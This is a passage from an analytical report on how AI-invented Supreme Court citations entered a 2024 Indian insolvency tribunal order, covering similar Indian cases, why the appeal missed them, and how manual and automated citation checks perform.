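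There is less evidence on Indian law, and the results are much worse. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) compared ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini and Llama 2 with a lawyer who had one year's experience. The models were chosen from an April 2024 ranking. Together with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May, they give a fair idea of what an Indian lawyer or tribunal could have been using in August 2024.

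Hemrajani asked each of them for at least five Indian cases relevant to a customer who had found insects in a restaurant drink. A manual check found that every case the models supplied was either invented or inapplicable to the facts. The lawyer, who had six hours and access to research materials, supplied real and relevant cases. Hemrajani suggests that the models' training data contained little Indian case law. However, the study covers only one legal problem and does not separate the invented cases from the irrelevant ones.

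The same models did well at other tasks. Hemrajani also asked them to draft a judgment in the restaurant dispute. Law students who did not know which drafts were machine-written rated the chatbots' work above the lawyer's, with Claude 3 first. Someone who used such a tool in 2024 could therefore have received a persuasive draft that cited worthless authorities, and could not have told this from the quality of the writing.

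Later models have improved, but the Indian evidence on citations is still limited. Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, tested leading models on India's public legal examinations, and the models consistently passed the multiple-choice papers. Lawyers also marked the models' long answers to the examination for advocates who file cases in the Supreme Court, and noted poor discipline in citing authority as one of the recurring faults.

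The lowest rates of invented citations for the strongest models of late 2026 come from a test of statute citations in Thai law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions taken from Thai court decisions. Without a search tool, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 statute sections it cited, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra each invented 0.2% of the sections they cited, and the weakest open model invented 53%.

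Statutes are an easier test than case law because the sections of an Act are numbered in sequence, so a plausible section number usually exists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that only 1.6% of 5,140 citations by 15 models pointed to a provision that did not exist, but 45.2% pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim. The most accurate model, GPT-5.4, was right 90.3% of the time. Nobody appears to have published a comparable rate for the newest models on case law, in India or elsewhere, so it is unclear how likely they are to repeat the errors in the 2024 order.

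### The evidence that AI produced these citations

The Supreme Court said in the first paragraph of its judgment that AI had generated the false material. The only basis for this in the rest of the judgment is an argument by Madhavi Divan, the director's counsel, that the citations were "probably AI-generated". The judges later recorded as "not in dispute" that some AI-generated paragraphs carried genuine citations.

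The judges themselves compared the citations with the law reports, which can show that a passage does not exist but not who or what wrote it. They named no AI tool and cited no prompt, chat log or account from anyone who had drafted the order. They also said they were not concerned with the cause of hallucinations, which they left to engineers and scientists.

The fact that nobody disputed that AI produced the passages is little evidence that it did. The bank was defending its claim on the merits and told the court that its counsel had not cited the cases, so it had no obvious reason to argue about where the passages came from. The judgment does not record that either side had seen anyone produce them. The argument that AI produced them therefore depends on the errors themselves and on how well other explanations account for them.

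The errors closely resemble ones that courts elsewhere have traced to AI. Liu and colleagues sorted the false citations in US filings into types, including cases that do not exist, names attached to another case's reference, and quotations that do not appear in the cited judgment. The tribunal's order contains all three. The State Bank citation has the same fault as one of the American examples, in which a lawyer cited a Pennsylvania decision called *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a New York case.

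The date is also consistent with AI use, since chatbots were widely available by August 2024. Of the eight practising Indian lawyers Hemrajani interviewed, three regularly used AI for legal work and three more had experimented with it.

Similar cases have since appeared in other Indian courts. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the two judges who later decided the Essel appeal objected to a trial court's reliance on non-existent judgments. LiveLaw's *Menace Of Citing AI-Generated Fake Judgments Rampant Not Just In India* reports that another Supreme Court bench called the practice "rampant in all Courts now". These cases make AI a more likely explanation for the Essel citations, but they are not fully independent evidence, because courts may be inferring AI use from the same pattern of errors.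 LiveLaw described the trial court's judgments as only "allegedly" AI-generated.

### Other possible explanations

**Ordinary mistakes.** Lawyers made citation errors long before chatbots. Liu and colleagues found 17 in US appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021. Typical ones were "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659", "Shervin" for "Shevin", and a quotation with a word or two changed. Each error was close to the correct version. "Kento" for "Kanto" in the tribunal's order could be a similar slip. But such slips do not produce whole paragraphs that appear in none of the cited judgments, let alone six in one order.

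Someone could have **copied the passages from a bad secondary source**, such as a digest, a website or an old research note. This would explain why most of them are worded in the third person, and a careless digest could attach a summary to the wrong case. An ordinary digest is much less likely to contain three Supreme Court decisions that do not exist, or to have entries that match six of Essel's objections so well. A source that did might itself have come from a language model.

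**A person could have invented all six passages deliberately.** People made up citations before AI too. Liu and colleagues point to one that a US court discussed in 2009, though they describe such cases as rare. But a forger who knew the law reports would have had little reason to use a reference that leads straight to an unrelated case, and nothing in the Supreme Court's judgment suggests that anyone set out to deceive.

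A drafter might have written out the propositions they hoped to support, added placeholder case names, and forgotten to replace them. That could explain the generic wording, but placeholders do not usually have complete and plausible references, and two of these references were correct.

A person and an AI model could also have both contributed. The person could have supplied the two genuine references and asked the model what the cases held, or edited the model's output afterwards. In either case, at least some of the false text would still have come from AI.

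Of these explanations, only a language model readily accounts for the correct format, the mixture of real and invented cases, and the close fit with the tribunal's conclusions. The chance that no model was involved is probably no more than a few per cent, although this is a judgement about the alternatives, not a measurement. Drafts with their editing history, chat records or a statement from the people who prepared the order could settle the matter. Even if a model generated the text, that would not show that anyone at the tribunal had used a chatbot, because the text could have entered the draft from material someone else had generated.

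## Did the lawyers or the tribunal introduce the false precedents?

The false passages could have reached the tribunal's order through the bank's lawyers, whose case they helped, or through someone who worked on the order for the bench. The evidence suggests the tribunal introduced them, but it consists mainly of a sworn statement from the bank, which had an interest in the answer, and the wording of the order. The Supreme Court made no finding on the question.

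### The bank's affidavit

The Supreme Court of India summarised an affidavit from Jammu and Kashmir Bank in paragraph 16. According to this summary, the bank's counsel did not cite the six judgments "at the bar", meaning in argument before the tribunal, and the tribunal found them through "its own research".

The bank could ask its lawyers what they had cited and check its files. It had no obvious way of knowing how the tribunal did its research, and the judgment gives no source for that part of the affidavit. If its own lawyers had not supplied the cases, the bank may have inferred that the tribunal had found them itself, because Essel's lawyers were unlikely to have supplied six rulings against their client.

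That reasoning depends on how much the bank's denial covers. Lawyers also hand in written submissions and bundles of judgments, sometimes after the hearing. A statement that counsel did not cite a case "at the bar" may cover those documents too, or it could refer only to oral argument. The judges paraphrased the affidavit, so the phrase may not be the bank's own.

The bank also had good reasons to deny responsibility. It was defending an order in its favour, which would have been much harder if its own lawyers had supplied the false cases. Those lawyers could have faced disciplinary proceedings, since the Court regards citing AI-generated judgments without checking them as misconduct by an advocate.

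On the other hand, a false denial would have been easy to expose. Essel's lawyer attended the tribunal hearing in person and would normally have received a copy of anything the bank filed. Pooja Ramesh Singh, the suspended director, was trying to overturn the order and had much to gain by showing that the bank had misled the tribunal. The judgment does not record that Singh's lawyers challenged the affidavit.

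The judges did not say whether they believed the bank. After summarising its affidavit, they asked how the appellate tribunal had missed the problem, then remarked on the hardship of verifying every judgment an advocate cites. That remark would fit a case in which lawyers had supplied the false citations, but the bank had just denied this. The judgment contains no explanation from the tribunal and does not identify who drafted the passages.

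### The wording of the tribunal's order

When an Indian court relies on a case that a lawyer cited, it often says so, in words such as "learned counsel for the petitioner relied on". The 2024 order, which Sinha wrote for the bench, does not attribute any of the six citations to a lawyer. It introduces the State Bank decision with "This Bench relies on the precedent" and uses similar phrases for *Everest Kento*, *V.S. Dempo* and *Sarbjit Singh*.

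The order summarises the parties' arguments in 35 paragraphs, 13 for the bank and 22 for Essel. The only precedent in these paragraphs is *Palogix*, the appellate ruling that Essel cited on powers of attorney. If the bank's lawyers had cited a Supreme Court ruling against each of six defences, the drafter would probably have mentioned at least one when summarising the bank's case.

This is not conclusive, because the drafter copied text from the parties' documents. The summary of Essel's case contains phrases such as "the claim against us" and "we respectfully request the dismissal", which must come from Essel's written submissions. The tribunal's findings also repeat parts of the bank's case almost word for word. In paragraph 17, the bank calls some of Essel's arguments "distractions from the core issue of debt and default", and in paragraph 50 the tribunal reaches the same conclusion in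 nearly the same words. The tribunal's answer to the argument about the 2017 renewal letter, just before the State Bank citation, closely follows the summary of the bank's argument.

The bench could therefore have copied a passage from one of the bank's documents into its findings without attribution. The phrase "This Bench relies on" shows that the bench adopted the citation, but not that it found the case on its own.

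But the borrowed sentences appear in both the summary of the bank's case and the findings, whereas the six citations appear only in the findings. This suggests that someone added the citations while writing the tribunal's reasons. Given this and the unchallenged affidavit, the tribunal was probably the source, with a likelihood of perhaps 85 to 90%. Most of the remaining doubt concerns written material from the bank.

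Even if the citations came from the tribunal, it is unclear whether they were found by a member of the bench, a research assistant or someone else who helped with the draft. The name at the head of the order identifies who wrote for the bench, but not who searched for case law or what tool they used.

The tribunal's file should contain the written submissions and any bundles of judgments, so it could probably show whether the lawyers supplied the cases. A report from the bench could explain anything the file left unclear. The Supreme Court's judgment does not mention a request for the file or such a report.

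### The Vijayawada property suit

In a property dispute from Vijayawada, Andhra Pradesh, the High Court did ask the judge for an explanation and received one. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao and another plaintiff had sued Gummadi Usha Rani and a second defendant for an injunction in 2019. In December 2024 the High Court told the trial court to appoint an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a site and reports to the court. The commissioner had to establish whether the disputed property lay within land the first defendant had bought under a 1989 deed.

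The commissioner reported in July 2025, and the defendants asked the trial court to strike out the report. They accused the commissioner of colluding with the plaintiffs and of ignoring the High Court's instruction to use an official surveyor. On 19 August 2025 the trial judge refused, holding that the report was a piece of evidence that the defendants could challenge at trial. The judge cited four decisions:

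- *Subramani v. M. Natarajan*, (2013) 14 SCC 95
- *Chidambaram Pillai v. SAL Ramasamy*, (1071) 2 SCC 68
- *Lakshmi Devi v. K. Prabha*, (2006) 5 SCC 551
- *Gajanan v. Ramdas*, (2015) 6 SCC 223

None of them exists. The year 1071 is presumably a slip for 1971, but both higher courts reproduced it in their own rulings.

The defendants went back to the High Court and complained that they could not find the four cases by reference or by name. According to the Andhra Pradesh High Court's *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025*, the High Court asked the trial judge for a report on 26 September 2025. The judge replied that this had been a first attempt at using an AI tool, and that the order included the four references the tool displayed because the judge had believed them to be genuine and relevant. The judge searched for them in law journals and official databases only after the High Court's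 request, and found nothing. The judge denied any intention to misrepresent the law and promised to take more care in future.

The High Court accepted this explanation and, on 21 January 2026, upheld the trial judge's order despite the invented citations. Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari reasoned that AI-invented citations invalidate an order only if they lead the judge to misstate the law or misapply it to the facts. He then checked the order against real Supreme Court decisions, including *Bandhua Mukti Morcha v. Union of India*. These decisions treat a commissioner's report as evidence that the parties can contest and that does not bind the court. The trial judge had said much the same, and the defendants could still raise their objections at trial, so the order had done them no harm.

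The defendants then petitioned the Supreme Court, where Justices P.S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe heard their case. In their order of 27 February, *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), the judges wrote that the case concerned them because of how the trial court had reached its decision, whatever the merits. They declared that a decision based on fake judgments was "not an error in the decision making" but misconduct, with legal consequences. The same two judges decided the Essel appeal four months later.

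They also told the trial court not to act on the commissioner's report for now, and asked the government's two most senior law officers and the Bar Council of India to respond. They appointed the senior advocate Shyam Divan to assist them. He is not the same person as Madhavi Divan, the senior advocate who represented the Essel director.

Yadav reports in *After trial judge cites AI-generated judgment, Supreme Court asks BCI* that, at a hearing on 5 May, the judges asked who is responsible when a judge's own research leads them to cite a non-existent judgment. They did not answer the question that day. They asked the Bar Council, orally and without a formal order, to set up a committee of experts on false citations by judges and lawyers, and scheduled a further hearing for 26 May.

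That date comes from Shrivastava (2026), in *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments*, a LiveLaw report that also describes the four judgments as "cited by a litigant". The trial judge's report contradicts that description. The mistake is understandable, because in most cases of this kind a lawyer or a litigant supplied the false citations. Still, it is a reason for caution about second-hand accounts of where such material came from.

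The Vijayawada case shows that a judge using AI can put invented Supreme Court decisions into an order without any lawyer's involvement. That makes the bank's account of the Essel order more plausible but does not confirm it.

### A customs penalty and an airline's appeal

False material has also appeared in other decisions by Indian judges and officials, though there is less evidence of how it got there. In October 2025 a senior customs officer in Surat imposed a penalty of about Rs 425 crore (4.25 billion rupees) on Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya for declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown ones. The Gujarat High Court upheld the penalty. Gadiya told the Supreme Court that AI had generated several of the judgments and articles in the officer's order. Two judges checked each of them.

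In *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya v. Union of India*, which the Supreme Court of India decided on 2 September 2026, some of the cases the officer had cited were reported to be nonexistent or to have fake citations. Others were reported to be real but not to support the officer's propositions. The government's lawyer did not contest this. Citing its Essel ruling, the Court set the penalty aside and sent the matter to a different officer of the same rank.

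The judges treated the officer as responsible for relying on the false material. They didn't explain in their brief order how the officer found the cases, or whether a colleague or an earlier departmental document supplied them. The evidence that this officer personally used an AI tool is therefore weaker than the evidence from Vijayawada.

In Delhi, an airline has accused a district judge of using AI to draft a judgment. The judge had ordered SNV Aviation, which operates Akasa Air, to pay a tour operator Rs 1.088 crore (10.88 million rupees) in a dispute over 640 tickets. The airline alleged that the judgment attributed non-existent legal propositions to real Supreme Court cases, the same error the tribunal made with *Everest Kento* and *Canara Bank*. It also alleged that the judge had used AI to explain why the cases the airline cited did not apply.

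In *SNV Aviation Pvt Ltd v. ABS Tour and Travels*, an order of 30 April 2026, two Delhi High Court judges said the drafting gave them a first impression that AI software might have been involved, but that they could not conclude this without further examination. They called for the trial court's record and suspended the award on condition that the airline deposited Rs 20 lakh (2 million rupees).

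The trial record should show which authorities each side put forward. A proposition that appears in none of the parties' documents probably came from the judge's side, and one that appears in a lawyer's written submissions probably came from the lawyer. The same comparison would be possible in the Essel case.

### When a party files the false cases

The insolvency appeal of Deepak Raheja, the promoter of the Bengaluru hotel company Gstaad Hotels, began much like Essel's. The NCLT in Mumbai admitted a lender's application against the company in July 2025, the NCLAT upheld the order in August, and the promoters went to the Supreme Court. The lender, Omkara Assets Reconstruction, had taken over the hotel's debt and was demanding Rs 666.53 crore, according to LatestLaws.

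In this case, the suspect citations were in Raheja's rejoinder, a written reply to the other side's case. In November 2025 Omkara's counsel, Neeraj Kishan Kaul, told the judges that the rejoinder relied on judgments that did not exist. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court to examine claim that imaginary AI-generated case laws were cited* puts the alleged number at over 100. Kaul also complained that the rejoinder cited the same ruling for different legal points. Some citations reportedly presented criminal rulings as insolvency precedents.

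Raheja's side soon conceded the error. CAalley's *Fake cases, twisted verdicts as petitioner files 'AI reply'* (2025), which reproduces a *Times of India* report from December, quotes his counsel, C.A. Sundaram, as saying, "I have never been more embarrassed." Sundaram read out an affidavit in which the advocate who had filed the rejoinder apologised unconditionally, and asked to withdraw the rejoinder. The judges replied that they could not ignore the matter, and asked why the advocate should take the blame when the rejoinder stated that the litigant had guided its drafting. They then heard the appeal on its merits.

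IBBI's *Supreme Court*, the insolvency regulator's list of the Court's orders, includes a 15 October 2026 ruling in Raheja's appeal. On the same day, LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags AI-Generated Fake Judgments In Compilation Filed By Party* (2026) reported that the Court had criticised an "undesirable incident" involving a compilation of cases submitted for the appellants. The date and the bench suggest that this is probably the same case. Thyagarajan's *Supreme Court laments lawyer blaming client for AI-generated fake judgments*, apparently about the same ruling, reports that the Court accused the filing advocate of shifting responsibility to the clients while "feigning ignorance" of the compilation's contents. A lawyer and client may disagree about who is to blame even when it is clear which side filed the false cases.

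### Why a bench's own research is harder to check

Omkara's lawyers found the problem in Raheja's rejoinder before the Supreme Court had decided anything. The opponent's scrutiny is the main protection when a party supplies a false precedent, because the opponent receives the document, has every reason to look for weaknesses in it, and can raise them before the judge decides.

The Andhra Pradesh High Court quotes an English example from May 2025, in which a man appealing against the solicitors' regulator cited a large number of cases. With its written argument, the regulator submitted a list of about 27 that it could not find. The judge thought two of these were real cases with small citation errors. When the judge asked about the others, the man denied using AI but admitted that he had never checked them.

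Judges and their staff can also check what the parties have filed. In another English case that the High Court quotes, a judicial assistant checked 45 citations in a claimant's papers and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. In January 2026 the Bombay High Court became suspicious of one party's written submissions partly because they contained green tick-marks and repetitive points, which it associated with tools like ChatGPT. The submissions named a supposed precedent without a reference or a copy.

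If the six citations came from the tribunal's own research after the hearing, Essel's lawyers could not have checked them before the order of 28 August 2024. By then Essel was already in insolvency proceedings, so finding the error could help it only through an appeal. Its lawyers also had less reason for suspicion than Omkara's lawyers did, because they were reading a neutral bench's decision instead of an opponent's argument.

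Lawyers may well produce more false citations than judges do, because they file far more documents and look for authorities that favour their clients. Kaul also told the Supreme Court in the Raheja case that judges who hear 70 to 80 cases would struggle to detect invented authorities themselves. An opponent who is careless or has no lawyer can also miss them. But a false citation that first appears in a judge's order has already influenced the decision, or at least the reasons for it, before anyone outside the court can object.

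A bench can avoid this by sending the parties the references it has found and inviting their comments before it rules. In the Essel case, either side could then have looked up the State Bank reference and found that it led to a criminal appeal about an engineering college.

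## Why did the appeal miss them, and how were they found?

Anyone who read the order of 28 August 2024 could have looked up its six Supreme Court citations. As far as the published record shows, nobody challenged the citations until the spring of 2026. By then, the bank and the suspended director, Pooja Ramesh Singh, had argued an appeal, and three members of the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal (NCLAT) had upheld the order.

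### What the appellate tribunal decided

The NCLAT held a preliminary hearing on Singh's appeal on 13 September 2024, sixteen days after the order, according to the extracts in TaxTMI's *2025 (9) TMI 760* (2025). It ruled almost a year later, on 11 September 2025. Justice Rakesh Kumar Jain wrote the ruling and sat with Justice Mohammad Faiz Alam Khan and a technical member, Naresh Salecha. Singh had won there before, in the State Bank case of April 2023, where IBBI names Singh as the appellant.

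In paragraph 12 of the 2025 ruling, the bench listed all six citations. It wrote that the National Company Law Tribunal (NCLT) had referred to them in holding that Essel's guarantee survived the two Bombay High Court orders of 2014. The bench quoted none of the passages and did not say whether the cases supported that holding. The paragraph comes after the facts and before the parties' arguments, so it is part of the case history, not the bench's reasoning.

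The list also misdescribes how the NCLT had used the cases. The NCLT had cited *V.S. Dempo* on a missing date of default and *Sarbjit Singh* on a bank officer's power of attorney, and neither point bears on whether the guarantee survived. Whoever drafted paragraph 12 seems to have taken the six names from the order without checking what each case was supposed to have decided.

According to LiveLaw, the bench had other grounds for its conclusion. It held that restructuring within the Essel group did not affect the guarantee, because clause 8 of the deed preserved it. It rejected the argument that the renewal letter of November 2017 had released Essel, since that letter kept all existing terms in force. It found that Essel had produced no evidence that the bank had ever discharged the guarantee. It also found that the letter of 12 December 2017, a request for the bank to release the guarantee,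 implied that the guarantee was still in force after the renewal. LiveLaw says Essel sent this letter, but the bank had told the NCLAT that it came from the borrower, Pan India Utilities.

The bench drew all of this from the deed and the correspondence, so it could reach its result without consulting any case law. Bar and Bench accordingly says that it recorded the six citations without relying on them. But the bench still endorsed the order that did rely on them. Tripathi reported on the day of the ruling that the NCLAT had found no error in that order.

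The NCLAT might have found the false cases if it had read clause 8 more closely. The clause covers absorption and amalgamation but does not mention a demerger. If that gap had troubled the bench, it would have wanted authority on guarantees and demergers, and the obvious place to start was *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure*, the invented decision that the NCLT had called "instrumental". But the NCLAT treated the whole restructuring as an "internal adjustment" that clause 8 covered, so it had no need for such authority.

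### Whether anyone raised the citations on appeal

The Supreme Court of India mentions two arguments that Singh made to the NCLAT, about the demerger and the renewal letter. Essel had already made both to the NCLT. According to the TaxTMI extracts, Singh's counsel argued that the High Court's orders were final because nobody had challenged them, and that the 2017 sanction letter had replaced the 2013 one. None of these arguments was about whether the cited cases existed.

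The chance that nobody raised the false judgments before the NCLAT is probably about 95%. The extracts from the ruling don't mention an objection, but this is weak evidence because they omit parts of it. Later events are stronger evidence. In 2026 Singh's senior counsel, Madhavi Divan, asked the Supreme Court for permission to file an affidavit setting out the discrepancies, which suggests that they were not already in the appeal papers. The Supreme Court judges also asked how the false judgments had got past the NCLAT. If Singh's lawyers had objected there and the bench had ignored them, the judges would almost certainly have mentioned it.

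That is a little surprising, because Singh was arguing that the demerger had moved the guarantee, and the order under appeal contained what looked like a binding Supreme Court ruling to the contrary. A lawyer in that position would normally read the ruling closely to find facts that differed from those in the client's case. Perhaps Singh's lawyers thought the contract and the High Court's orders gave them a stronger argument, or that the quoted passage was all they needed to know about the ruling.

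The bank's lawyers also had a reason to look up the six cases. According to the bank, its counsel had not cited them, so its lawyers would have first read about them in the order. Six Supreme Court decisions in their client's favour would have been very useful on appeal. Yet in the published extracts, the bank's submissions are about the deed, the renewal letter and the December 2017 letter. Its lawyers may have been content to defend the order on the simplest grounds available. Nothing in the published record suggests that they knew the cases were false.

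### Why the bench did not look

The best-supported explanation is that nobody asked the appeal bench to check the precedents and its reasoning did not require it to. Appeal judges spend most of their time on the points the parties dispute. Here the parties disputed the meaning of a deed and two letters, and the bench decided the appeal on those documents.

The Supreme Court offered a broader explanation, that courts and tribunals "implicitly trust lawyers" when they refer to precedents. The two judges have seen the practice for decades, so this is credible as a general description, but they did not claim to know what had happened inside the NCLAT. It also fits this appeal imperfectly, because the citations reached the NCLAT in another tribunal's order and probably no lawyer had ever put them forward. Trust probably still played a large part, since a bench has, if anything, less reason to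 doubt another tribunal's citations than an advocate's, but the evidence for this is indirect.

The date also matters because, although fabricated cases had been in the news abroad since 2023, there had been fewer warnings in India by September 2025 than there would be a year later. The NCLAT ruled two weeks before the Andhra Pradesh High Court asked the Vijayawada trial judge to explain four invented citations, and about two months before the Supreme Court heard the complaint against Deepak Raheja's lawyers.

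Some evidence suggests that people start checking citations only after they have come across fabricated ones. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, against 2.8 for those who never had. Only 28.9% reported any formal training in the ethical use of AI, although 81.6% knew that filing invented cases could amount to contempt of court. The students were volunteers describing their own habits, and more careful students may notice more fabrications. The survey is also only loosely relevant to experienced tribunal members.

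The NCLAT also gave the false cases a second official source by repeating the list. The repetition suggests that nobody checked the cases but does little to explain why, and it can mislead later readers. Someone who searches for *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure* can now find it in an appellate ruling, with a full reference and nothing to indicate that it might be false.

### Vacancies and backlogs

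Workload is the explanation with the least evidence behind it, though official figures do show that the tribunals were busy. On 6 August 2024, three weeks before the Essel order, the Ministry of Corporate Affairs' *Vacancy in NCLT* (2024) put the NCLT at about 75% of its full strength. A second reply to Parliament that day, the ministry's *Pendency in NCLT and NCLAT* (2024), showed that more than half of the NCLT's pending cases, and 1,365 of the NCLAT's, had been waiting for over a year. Most of the vacancies had been filled by the following March, according to an NCLT membership list (2025). The Ministry of Law and Justice's *Cases pending in tribunals* (2025) has figures for both tribunals from December 2025, three months after the NCLAT's ruling.

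| Date | Measure | NCLT | NCLAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2024 | Pending cases | 19,770 | 3,019 |
| 6 August 2024 | Members in post | President and 46 of 62 | Not given |
| 7 March 2025 | Members in post | President and 60 of 62 | Not given |
| 4 December 2025 | Members in post | President and 55 of 62 | Chairperson and 10 of 11 |
| 4 December 2025 | Pending cases | 14,961 | 410 |

The last NCLAT figure is hard to believe. The Ministry of Corporate Affairs' *Appeals from NCLT to NCLAT and Supreme Court* (2025) shows that the NCLAT received 3,379 cases and disposed of 2,575 in the year to March 2025, so its backlog grew by about 800. Counts of the NCLT's backlog also differ. ThePrint's *India's Insolvency & Bankruptcy Code is struggling to deliver* cites a parliamentary committee's count of 30,600 pending cases, about twice the ministry's number.

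The number of cases the NCLAT disposed of is a better measure of the pressure on its members. If eleven people dealt with 2,575 cases in benches of two or three, each took part in roughly 470 to 700 in the year, or two to three every working day. Some of those cases would have been withdrawn or ended quickly on procedural grounds, but members still had to fit a contested appeal such as Essel's around the rest of their caseload.

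Support staff, who might do the checking, were scarcer than members. The Ministry of Law and Justice reported that the NCLAT had filled 20 of its 111 sanctioned staff posts and the NCLT 60 of its 320. These numbers probably leave out contract workers, since a parliamentary committee found that more than 95% of the NCLT's workforce was on contract. The committee complained of high turnover and lost expertise in its recommendations, which the Press Information Bureau published as *Review of Functioning of Tribunal System in the Country*. The shortage of members has since returned. In September 2026, the NCLT's bar association claimed that at least 18 benches were sitting for only half the day (Thyagarajan, *18 NCLT Benches holding half-day sittings due to member shortage*).

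No official document or court ruling connects any of these figures with the Essel citations. The NCLT's vacancies might help explain why someone there took a shortcut in August 2024, but they explain little about the appeal. The NCLAT had the appeal for a year, with nearly all its posts filled if the December 2025 figure is a fair guide. Even with fewer cases to hear, the bench might not have checked citations that neither side had questioned.

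### How the false citations came to light

On 22 September 2025, the Supreme Court ordered that matters stay as they stood, which kept the insolvency process on hold for the nine months until the final judgment. Without that order, creditors could have made substantial progress toward approving a rescue plan or liquidating the company before anyone examined the case law.

Divan raised the problem at a hearing before Justices P.S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe. Bar and Bench reported that the next hearing was due on 12 May, so this one probably took place in April or early May 2026. Divan said that only two of the citations checked out, and the judges replied that the matter concerned the integrity of the proceedings. They allowed the affidavit but said they would also consider the merits.

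Nobody has explained publicly who first looked the cases up, or why. The change of court is one likely reason. The Supreme Court hears insolvency appeals only on questions of law, so an appellant who has lost twice on the meaning of a contract has a strong incentive to examine the legal authorities cited in the tribunals' rulings. The judges' interest in the subject may also have played a part, since their February 2026 order in the Vijayawada dispute gave any lawyer preparing a case for them good reason to check the citations.

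By the final hearing, Divan was arguing the false citations first and the merits second. The bank's lawyers responded on the merits, and the judges recorded that the falsity of the material was "not in dispute". The judges still checked all six citations themselves and separated the invented decisions from the real ones, which the parties' agreement had not done.

### How to check a citation by hand

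The Supreme Court publishes its judgments free on its website and in e-SCR, the online edition of its official law reports. A reader can search these by party name, date or words in the text. Looking up a page reference in the commercial SCC series may require a subscription or a law library. For a Supreme Court citation with a quotation, the check goes roughly like this:

1. Search for the two party names and the approximate year. *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty* should appear at once.
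2. If nothing appears, search for each party separately and try other spellings. A search for "Everest Kento" could miss a case listed under "Kanto".
3. Check that the reference leads to the same case. This step exposes the State Bank citation.
4. Open the judgment and search for five or six distinctive words from the quotation, then for another phrase in case the first contains a typing error.
5. Read the surrounding paragraphs to see whether the Court was deciding the point, or only describing what a party or a lower court had said.

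The judgment itself has to turn up. A mention in a later ruling is not enough, as paragraph 12 of the NCLAT's decision demonstrates.

Nobody appears to have timed these checks for Indian cases. Someone used to the websites would probably need two or three minutes to find a real case under the right name and another five to search its text. Showing that a case does not exist takes longer, perhaps ten to fifteen minutes, because a misspelling or a gap in the database can also produce an empty result. Liu and colleagues make the same observation about American citations. On these estimates, checking all six of the NCLT's citations would have taken a little over an hour, not counting a full reading of the three real judgments. The first invented case would have aroused suspicion within about fifteen minutes.

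An hour is short compared with a year-long appeal, but the Supreme Court pointed out that the same effort for every authority in every case would be a serious burden. A bench could limit the work to decisions that appear to settle a disputed point. In the Essel appeal, that would have meant checking *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure* first.

### How well automatic checkers work

Software could do part of this, and Liu and colleagues built a test to measure how well. They took 1,000 excerpts from US federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were in general use, and planted errors in half of them. They then added the 300 AI-written case holdings from Dahl and colleagues' dataset. About a quarter of the collection's 4,499 citations were false in some way.

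The researchers tried the checkers on 390 of these excerpts. In the main set-up, a language model could search a free database of American judgments and the web, open what it found, and take up to 30 steps per excerpt. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which uses such tools in its own way. Recall is the share of false passages that a checker found, and precision is the share of its warnings that were correct. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

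| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 with search tools | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5 without search tools | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with search tools | 28.9% | 65.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B with search tools | 21.1% | 55.1% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search tools | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 12.0% | 41.1% | 18.6% |

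Almost all the models with search tools found more than 80% of the non-existent cases and mismatched names. Four of the NCLT's six citations had these faults. GPT-5 also found 95.2% of the altered quotations, where the researchers had changed only a word or two. The passages attributed to *Everest Kento* and *Canara Bank* were entirely invented, so they should be easier to catch once the software has opened the judgment. GPT-5 did worst on wrong page numbers within a real case, finding 52.8% of them.

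For an order like the NCLT's, the checker would not have to find everything, because one correct warning should be enough to make a person look at the rest. Even at Claude Code's recall of 62.8%, the chance of missing all six would be about three in a thousand if the misses were independent. They are not quite independent, since a gap in the database could hide several at once, but a working checker with access to Indian judgments would very probably have flagged at least one.

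False alarms are the bigger practical problem. About six in ten of GPT-5's warnings were wrong, even in a collection with far more false citations than ordinary court papers have. If only 1% of citations were false and Claude Code wrongly flagged true ones at the same rate as in the test, roughly one warning in eleven would be right. This estimate is approximate because it treats each flagged passage as one citation. Staff would still have far fewer citations to check by hand than if they looked up every one, provided they did not start ignoring the warnings.

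Many false alarms came from gaps in the free database. The test contained 132 genuine citations that the database could not find by reference. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5 more often looked elsewhere and flagged 25%. But GPT-5 was slow, averaging 15.3 steps per excerpt, and it ran out of steps on 29.5% of excerpts. The excerpts typically contained two citations, whereas a full brief can contain hundreds.

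GPT-5 was released in August 2025, only weeks before the NCLAT's ruling, so the appellate bench could not realistically have used a checker this good during most of the appeal. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still need access to the judgments. Liu and colleagues contrast the United States, where commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search, with Canada, where a free national service has nearly all decisions since 2001. India is between the two for Supreme Court cases, because the judgments are free but a private publisher controls the most widely used page references. The Court's own INSC numbers avoid this problem, but all six of the NCLT's citations used the commercial references.

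## What did the Supreme Court decide, and is its rule sound?

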